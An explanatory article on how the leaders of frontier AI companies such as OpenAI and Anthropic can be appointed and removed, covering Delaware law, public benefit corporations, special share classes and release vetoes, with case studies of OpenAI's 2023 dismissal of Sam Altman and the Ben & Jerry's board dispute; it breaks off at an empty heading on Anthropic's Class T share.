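# Removal and safety clauses for the leaders of frontier AI companies

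## How company leaders are appointed and dismissed, and what a special clause adds

Frontier AI companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are Delaware corporations with stockholders, a board of directors and a chief executive, like most large American businesses. Unlike most businesses, both have added special terms to their founding documents and contracts. Some of these terms allow a body set up to protect the company's mission to dismiss directors. Others allow a committee to stop the release of a model, or stockholders to cancel the special powers. The usual justification is the risk posed by the technology. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure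 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### The ordinary rules

In Delaware, stockholders elect the directors and the directors pick the chief executive, as set out in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Under section 141, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any or all of the directors with or without cause, meaning whether or not a director has done anything wrong. Directors cannot remove each other in this way. If the board is staggered, so that only some seats come up for election each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If a particular class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class vote on removing that director without cause.

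Dismissing a chief executive is easier. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers, and the length of their terms, to the bylaws or the board. In practice the board has "carte blanche" to hire and fire, according to a JD Supra note for founders written after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors could therefore meet and three of them could dismiss the chief executive.

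An executive post and a board seat are separate. An executive who loses the job keeps any board seat until a successor takes it, the stockholders vote them off, or they resign. A director may sign a resignation in advance that takes effect on a stated event. Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that in 2023 OpenAI's board removed Greg Brockman as chairman but kept him on as president, and that Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat.

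Anyone outside the board who wants to remove a chief executive normally has to act through the board. This applies even to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body that elects most of the company's directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can also remove those directors, but its powers in the prospectus do not include dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trust would have to find directors willing to do it.

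Investors in start-ups ask for board seats along with their shares, and Fan and Nguyen list the hiring and firing of senior management among the things those seats can influence. Founders bargain for protection against removal. JD Supra's suggestions for them include shares with extra votes, a veto over their own removal and an employment contract that allows dismissal only for cause. Special rules about who can dismiss a leader are old, but most concern money and control, and it is unusual to tie them to the safety of a product.

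### Which document holds the term

A power to dismiss is only as firm as the document that contains it, because different people can rewrite each one.

| Document | What it usually settles | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (certificate of incorporation) | Classes of shares, who elects which directors, the public benefit, required majorities | The board proposes and stockholders vote; a special class may also have to consent | Anyone, since the state keeps it on file |
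| Bylaws | Meetings, quorums, officers' posts | Stockholders, and also the board if the charter allows it | Stockholders; everyone, once the company lists its shares |
| Stockholder agreement | Promises among investors, founders and the company, such as board nominations and consent rights | The signatories, on the agreement's own terms | Often only the signatories |
| Trust agreement | Who the trustees are, how they choose successors, how the trust can end | Whoever the agreement names | Often only the parties |
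| Employment contract | Duties, pay, grounds for dismissal | The company and the executive | Both parties; a listed company has to file those of its top executives |

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* ranks the charter above the bylaws. Bylaws may not contradict the charter, and neither may contradict the law. Stockholders can always amend the bylaws, even where the charter also lets the board amend them, so a removal power that exists only in the bylaws gives little protection against a determined majority of stockholders. The charter offers stronger protection. It can require a supermajority (a vote above one half, such as two thirds) for any corporate action, and it can limit the directors' powers or give some of them to other people.

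Anthropic's case shows how much the choice of document matters, because a reader of its charter alone would have seen the trust's powers but not the means of ending them. The charter is a public record, and according to Willison (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from the State of Delaware and shared them online. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about those copies, described the voting thresholds for changing the trust's terms as the only new information of even moderate importance. In October 2026, shortly before the company listed its shares, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed a later version in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no term that let other stockholders override the trust. loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that date. Nor was the voting agreement that might bind the trust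 in its choice of directors.

Unlike most companies, OpenAI has a published memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The memorandum covers control of OpenAI's board and the power to halt a release, and OpenAI presumably cannot change it alone. By contrast, a company can usually rewrite its own safety policies, such as its rules for testing models, without asking its stockholders or anyone else.

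### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's public benefit, in the wording Willison reproduced, is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

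The balancing duty is closer to a permission than to a safety rule. A director satisfies it with any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit, so the public cannot sue over a breach. Stockholders can sue if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Because of Anthropic's size, its listing in November 2026 therefore greatly reduced the holding needed to sue. The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit, but the statute does not require it to publish the report.

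The first written Delaware decision on how the balancing duty works in a change of control came in July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) describes the case, *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that finances international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The deal let the lenders convert debt into stock, raising their holding from about 25 to about 85 per cent. A governance agreement also let them name a majority of the board and required their consent to hire or fire management. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not looked hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the claim because directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to pursue the best price alone, and the plaintiffs had not alleged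 that these directors failed to inform themselves about the other two interests they must balance.

The ruling concerned a sale of control, but the same test would apply to any decision that calls for the balance, including one about safety. A board would have a good defence if it held back a profitable model for safety's sake, and very probably also if it released the model after carefully discussing the risks. The statute also doesn't change how directors are appointed, so whoever has the votes can replace directors whose balance they dislike. The statute permits directors to favour safety, and a company that wants more than that has to write it into its own governing documents.

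### Removal clauses, safety triggers and release vetoes

Three kinds of term do this work, and commentators often run them together. A removal clause lays down who may dismiss a director or executive, by what vote and on what grounds. An invented example:

> *The Trustees may remove any Mission Director, with or without cause, by the written vote of four of the five Trustees.*

Clauses of this kind are in force at Anthropic and OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Both bodies are guardians, meaning that they hold power over a board to serve the company's mission and not as investors (though the Foundation also owns 26 per cent of the business). Neither power depends on a safety event, so a guardian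 may use it over safety, for another reason, or not at all.

A safety trigger takes some of that discretion away. It names an event in advance and attaches a consequence to it, such as a review, a suspension or a removal. Again invented:

> *If the Independent Assessor finds that the Company released a Covered Model without completing the Required Tests, the Chief Executive is suspended until the Board has voted on dismissal.*

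Delaware law leaves room for a charter clause that removes or suspends a leader when a defined safety event occurs. Under section 102(d), nearly any charter provision may depend on facts outside the charter, including a finding by "any person or body", so long as the charter makes clear how those facts operate. Yet the public record shows no frontier company with such a clause, which for now is only a proposal. The closest provision in force is milder. According to loops, Anthropic must notify its trust before taking certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust then decides how to respond.

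A release veto acts on the product and leaves the leaders in their posts. It is a right to delay or stop the release of a model that management wants to release. Invented:

> *The Company shall not release a Covered Model while a written objection by the Safety Committee stands.*

OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive or a designee decides. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires such decisions to go to the board. Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee.

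These terms are poor substitutes for one another. Dismissing a leader is so disruptive that a guardian may well tolerate a series of small breaches first. A veto is less disruptive, but it doesn't stop the company from using a dangerous model internally, and it leaves the person who wanted the release in charge. A trigger takes effect without anyone having to decide to act, but it depends on a definition written years earlier and on whoever rules that the event has happened.

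### What the clauses are for

The main purpose of a special clause is to make a promise of caution hold once breaking it becomes profitable. A young company with no product gives up little by promising to stop if its models become dangerous. Keeping that promise may cost billions when a model is ready and a rival has already released its own. If the founders can cancel the promise alone, investors and the public have reason to expect that they will. A charter term that can't be changed without someone else's consent prevents the founders from doing this, or at least from doing it unnoticed.

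The second purpose of a special clause is to prevent anyone from profiting from a breach. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the arrangement as outside counsel, describe the trustees in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as experts in AI and ethics whose power to elect directors would grow over time to a majority of the board. The obvious objection is that people with no financial interest in a company have nothing to lose by running it badly. Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticises both companies for letting "self-appointed" guardians decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice, and suggests that this risk can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors the right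 to remove the trustees.

Clauses can also give leaders a reason to report bad news. A board learns most of what it knows about a model from the managers it supervises, and OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. What a clause punishes matters more here than how severely it punishes. A clause that punishes concealment makes reporting an accident the safe choice for a chief executive, whereas one that punishes the accident itself gives them a strong reason to hide it.

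The remaining purpose is to protect a cautious leader from investors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most stockholder matters, and public stockholders divide the rest. The company's filing called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. On this view, a chief executive who delays a release needs protection from investors who would rather have the revenue.

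But shielding leaders from removal makes it harder to hold them to their promise. A clause that keeps investors from dismissing a chief executive for being careful also keeps them from dismissing one who has stopped being careful. Drafters can't limit the protection to cautious leaders, but they can choose who keeps the power to remove a leader. Anthropic has tried to do this by letting the founders outvote public shareholders on three of the seven directors and letting the trust replace the other four. Whether this works depends on whether the trustees would act against the founders, who, as Frazier pointed out, helped choose the first trustees. His description of the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" seems about right.

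## What happened when these powers were used: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben and Jerry's in 2021

Guardians have seldom used such powers against the people who run or fund a company. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only three firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that combined profit-seeking investors with a self-appointed body of guardians able to overrule them for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. Anthropic's trust had not yet faced an open conflict when they wrote. The guardians at the other two firms challenged management or the owner and lost.

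### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Microsoft held 49 per cent of that company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors received a written warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the company's duty to its mission came before profit.

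The nonprofit's board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman and president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, these six could vote each other off the board. The nonprofit had no stockholders, and according to Fried and Reiter, its certificate of incorporation made the directors its only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove one another. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman from both his job and the board, and Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to do so.

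At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman did not attend the call. The board publicly gave one reason, Altman's lack of candour with directors, which it said was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

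Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture fund that was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, also pressed for his return. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the directors wrote to staff that they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, together with colleagues from OpenAI. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman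 came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

After four days the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new "initial" board. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the new board was to recruit more members, improve the company's governance and oversee an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

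### The directors' reasons

Stokel-Walker reports that the independent reviewers attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently at least part of the reason. They rely mainly on press reports that some directors thought Altman was bringing products to market too fast and telling the board too little about it. They also acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, and that "perhaps they just did not like him".

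Toner gave her own explanation in a May 2024 interview, which Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* summarises. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

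Witnesses revealed more under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival company. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and sought $150 billion in damages, payable to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which made the suit in effect a second attempt to remove Altman.

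Sutskever's testimony suggests that the decision was less hasty than it had appeared. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had compiled a document, 52 pages long by his account, on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He said that Altman's conduct was not conducive to "any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all subjects). He also confirmed that in the days after the dismissal, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

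In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. By her account, Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Yet she had wanted Altman to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for another of Musk's companies, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that management had released ChatGPT without consulting it.

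When asked about such accusations, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's suit on 18 May 2026. The verdict decided his claims about the nonprofit, but not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

Much of this evidence comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, in a case brought by a competitor, so it deserves somewhat less weight. It still narrows the dispute over the board's motive. The complaints concerned Altman's honesty more than any particular dangerous model, which fits what the reviewers concluded. But some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety checks, and a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it about those checks. In that sense safety was part of the reason for removing him, even if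 nobody on the board thought a disaster was close. A safety clause triggered by accidents or dangerous capabilities would probably not have applied at OpenAI in 2023, but one triggered by false statements about safety reviews might have.

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To secure the deal, it agreed to leave some control with independent directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had eleven seats, of which Unilever filled two. The other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and nobody could remove any of them unless a majority of the nine requested it.

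The independent directors of Ben and Jerry's had much narrower powers than OpenAI's board. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the finances and operations, and every employee ultimately reported to the chief executive. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block a use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

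Unilever and the directors of Ben and Jerry's kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to Unilever's plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan.

The arrangement broke down over Israel, where a businessman named Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. His licence also covered territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. After years of pressure from activists, the directors wanted to end sales in those territories. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so in practice leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. The Unilever-appointed chief executive nonetheless added a sentence to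 the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors disowned that sentence the same day in a statement to NBC News.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had been buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022. The directors' attempt to end his sales had helped to make them permanent, because the settlement gave him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished, including the Hebrew version of the brand name.

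The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a settlement that December, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. They sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

As the spin-off took effect, the new parent amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. The articles of incorporation had protected the directors against removal, but the new limit immediately forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, which left only the parent's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission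 to challenge the legality of the bylaw change.

### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter generalize from these two cases. Investors can judge ordinary directors by profit and replace them. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no comparable measure, so a company cannot reward the mission's guardians for pursuing it well. If the guardians choose their own successors, investors cannot replace them either. Most critics conclude that such guardians will eventually give in to those with money at stake. Fried and Reiter add that guardians who lose nothing themselves from a drastic step may take one that hurts both investors and the mission, an outcome they call "double trouble".

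In Fried and Reiter's reading, Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a lot of money and brought about permanent sales in Israel. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, yet Altman stayed in charge and most of the directors left the board. Researchers known for putting safety first, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to let a large majority of its investors dismiss them, as Anthropic does. They argue that this right lowers the risk to investors but weakens the guardians' ability to protect society. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

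The damage to investors is harder to establish than the argument suggests. OpenAI's investors went through a frightening few days, but the sale of employees' shares soon resumed, and by May 2026 the company was worth almost $1 trillion, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period around the boycott announcement, but the company also published disappointing results at about that time, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but the longer the period, the less of the fall one can attribute to the Ben and Jerry's dispute. Fried and Reiter list the departure of Unilever's chief executive among the events of the dispute,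 but that departure also followed a failed bid for part of the drug maker GSK.

The Ben & Jerry's case better supports the claim that guardians defeat their own mission, because the directors got the reverse of what they wanted. But it also supports a different explanation. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, attributes the problem to a structure that leaves the subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. On that view, the directors failed because they had too little power, since they could object to a licence but could not stop Unilever from giving the business away.

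The claim about OpenAI depends on what the company would be like now if the directors had not dismissed Altman, which nobody can know. Some of the people who left might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter count Murati's departure as a loss for safety, but she had not wanted the board to dismiss Altman.

Two cases are also very few, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and they are the two that made the news. When guardians object in private and management backs down, outsiders rarely hear of it. The Waterbury factory dispute, for example, became public only because the directors mentioned it in a lawsuit fourteen years later. During Ben & Jerry's twenty quiet years, the directors may have had other successes of this kind, or they may seldom have asked for anything expensive. Nobody has counted such cases, so the failure rate of guardians is unknown.

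Poor preparation could also explain much of what went wrong. Foley & Lardner point out that OpenAI's directors had no communication plan, appointed two interim chief executives in quick succession and showed little sign of having taken outside advice first. They also seem to have ignored the effect on the pending share sale. Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but the specialists Atkins consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) put more weight on poor governance. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. In either case, a better-prepared board with the same rights might have done better.

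Most of OpenAI's directors were gone within days, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors within five years, even though Fried and Reiter call both sets of guardians "fully insulated" because no vote of investors could remove them. OpenAI's investors turned out not to need a right to dismiss the guardians, but having one might have given them a less destructive way to force the directors out, and perhaps warned the directors not to go so far. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians under such a threat to "back off" when investors strongly object.

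But the older criticism predicts that guardians will back off. Investors can withhold money, a founder may be too valuable to cross, and employees paid in shares have reason to prefer profit. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and describes a drift towards profit as perhaps inevitable. Toner and McCauley, who had served on OpenAI's board, reached a similar view. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), they wrote that "even with every advantage" self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice", and they called for regulation. Fried and Reiter agree at least that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because unguarded rivals would quickly take up any profitable business the guarded ones gave up.

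OpenAI's history fits both criticisms. By Toner's account, the board tolerated being misled for years, and Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he voted to do so. The directors then used their most drastic power. A board is likely to do too little for a long time and then suddenly dismiss the leader if dismissal is the only sanction it is confident it can impose.

### What the directors lacked in 2023

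No one seriously disputes that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Foley & Lardner warns lawyers not to "confuse legal control with actual power", and the episode shows fairly precisely what power the directors lacked.

The support of the staff mattered most. A model developer is worth little without its researchers, so when nine in ten employees threatened to resign, they effectively had a veto. Loyalty to Altman was one reason for the threat, but money was probably another. Employees could not freely sell their shares, and the dismissal had derailed a sale that would have made many of them rich. (Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was by then worth about $7 billion.) The directors had done nothing to prepare the staff, because they were afraid of what Altman would do if he found out. Toner said this was why the dismissal came as such a surprise.

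The board also failed to explain itself. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive for dishonesty has to show people some of the evidence, but this one had a 52-page document on Altman's conduct and published one sentence of reasons. Even Murati, whom it had just put in charge, could not get a fuller justification. The board may have had good reason to be cautious. Toner said that employees were "scared" to go against Altman, and publishing the evidence could have exposed those who had complained. But her own public account came six months too late to affect the outcome, and until then the public heard the story from Altman's side.

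The directors also had no successor who could hold the company together. Murati led it for two days and then signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Shear came from outside and had no time to win anyone over. The talks with Anthropic suggest that the directors were still looking for someone to lead OpenAI after they had dismissed Altman.

Finally, the company depended on a single funder. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied the computing power for OpenAI's research and could afford to hire the whole staff. The nonprofit had no control over how Microsoft spent its money. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they would still have jobs doing much the same work under the same leader.

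Better drafting could have fixed some of these problems. A company can name an interim successor in advance, and its bylaws can require the board to explain a chief executive's dismissal to the staff. But clauses cannot create staff loyalty or a choice of funders, and a board without them may be able to dismiss a chief executive only when few people object.

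## Special shares that appoint and remove directors

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman directly in 2023. Since October 2025, the commercial company has had its own board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that lets it choose that board's members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a similar share. As far as public records show, neither the Foundation nor the Trust can dismiss a chief executive except through the company's directors.

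### How a share with no economic value controls a board

An ordinary share entitles its owner to any dividends, part of the price if someone buys the company, and a vote on who sits on the board. A Delaware charter can split these rights among different classes of stock. For example, it can create a share that never pays its owner anything but lets them elect most of the directors.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is an extreme example. At the price that Anthropic (2026) announced, buyers paid about $81 billion for 980 million Class A shares. Each of those shares has one vote, but the buyers cannot count on electing any directors. The trust's one Class T share has no claim on profits and elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Class A holders can vote on the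 other three, but the co-founders' single Class F share outvotes them. The co-founders decide by majority how to vote that share. Any four of the seven co-founders therefore control all three seats, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

A contract could also give an outside body the right to name directors, but a share is more secure. Under Delaware's rules, only the class that elects a director can vote to remove that director without cause, so other stockholders can't easily undo the guardian's choices. The guardian also keeps its power when the company raises money. The Foundation's 26 per cent of OpenAI's business could shrink whenever the company sells stock to someone else, but its right to appoint the directors would stay the same. However, a special share gets its powers from the charter, so anyone who could amend the charter freely could take those powers away.

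Companies have long separated voting power from financial ownership, and Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's five classes of stock with arrangements associated with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the *New York Times*. But Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas founders and families with extra votes usually also own a good deal of ordinary stock and so lose money when the company does.

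### OpenAI's Class N stock

The Foundation's rights date from the reorganisation of October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions, which the California Attorney General (2025) set down in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and it also has the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. (Anthropic has a Class N too, but that is an unrelated non-voting stock, held mostly by business partners.)

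The word "sole" applies to appointing directors, not to removing them. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) makes the same distinction in its summary of the conditions, so the wording is probably deliberate. It suggests that someone else can also remove directors, most likely other stockholders. The memorandum bars the company from creating new stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors" without the Foundation's consent, but exempts Class B stock. That exemption would be unnecessary if Class B stock carried no vote connected with directors, and since the Foundation alone appoints them, the vote may well concern removal.

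This is only an inference, and such a vote would depart from Delaware's default rule. If other stockholders do have such a vote, they could remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. They could put pressure on the Foundation by repeatedly removing its appointees, but they could not install a board of their own.

The Foundation also has to approve certain decisions in writing before the company can take them. The company needs its consent to:

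- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- rewrite the part of the charter that states its mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock with a vote on directors, apart from the Class B exception;
- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

These rights would probably let the Foundation block a term limit on its appointees like the one Ben & Jerry's parent company wrote into the bylaws. The limit would need the Foundation's consent, provided a court agreed that it hurt Class N stock more than other stock. The list doesn't include hiring, dismissing or paying the chief executive. If the Foundation dislikes the company's board's decisions on these matters, its remedy under the memorandum is to change the board.

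The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors or materially weakens Class N stock. The same requirement applies to moving either organisation's headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out required facts does not count as filed. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal and bill the Foundation for their work.

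The memorandum does not let the attorney general refuse permission. An attorney general who objected would have to rely on the office's general powers over charities, or take a dispute over the memorandum to the agreed San Francisco court. Still, three weeks' notice is long enough to start a public argument or a lawsuit. The notice also offers some protection if the Foundation's directors might agree to give their powers away, which the Foundation's own consent rights can't do. Replacing the company's directors requires no notice.

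OpenAI's charter also had to require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors, like those of other public benefit corporations, have to balance stockholders' financial interests with other considerations. Whether OpenAI's stricter duty covers the dismissal of a chief executive would depend on the reason for it. Directors who dismissed a chief executive for lying about a model's safety tests could plausibly rely on it. If their complaint were general dishonesty, as the 2023 board's public complaint was, they would probably have to consider stockholders' losses too.

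### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The Foundation's power to replace the company's board is most useful if different people sit on the two boards, but the 2025 conditions require very little separation. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. Within a year, by late October 2026, at least one more Foundation director had to be someone who was not on the company's board. This condition would have been pointless if another director had already met it, so Kolter was presumably the only Foundation director without a seat at the company in October 2025. The two attorneys general did not name the second person or require a third.

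A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management. Employees cannot qualify as independent, but the company's board otherwise decides who does. An independent director of the company can also serve on the Foundation's board, and the memorandum does not bar the chief executive from sitting on both boards.

To see how much the overlap matters, suppose that the Foundation has eight directors, that every company director also sits on the Foundation's board, and that everyone attends and votes. Five votes at the Foundation are then enough to replace the company's directors. The table compares how many shared directors would have to turn against the chief executive on each route.

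| Directors on the Foundation's board only | Shared directors | Shared directors needed to act through the Foundation | Shared directors needed to dismiss the chief executive at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With Kolter as the only Foundation director outside the company's board, Class N stock adds nothing in this example. He would need four shared directors to join him, and those four could dismiss the chief executive at the company without the Foundation. With a second outsider, the stock matters only if the six shared directors split three to three. The Foundation could overrule a company board united behind the chief executive only if five of the Foundation's eight directors sat outside that board. Different board sizes would change these figures, but two outsiders on a board of about this size will rarely be able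 to do much alone.

The overlap has benefits, since shared directors already know what the company is doing and a Foundation board full of outsiders might be easy to mislead. But directors on both boards have two sets of duties, and using the Class N stock would mean voting out their colleagues or themselves. The memorandum's remedy is annual training to remind them that they owe their duties to the mission. This training inspires little confidence because the company's own chief compliance officer gives it, together with outside lawyers.

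### Anthropic's Class T share

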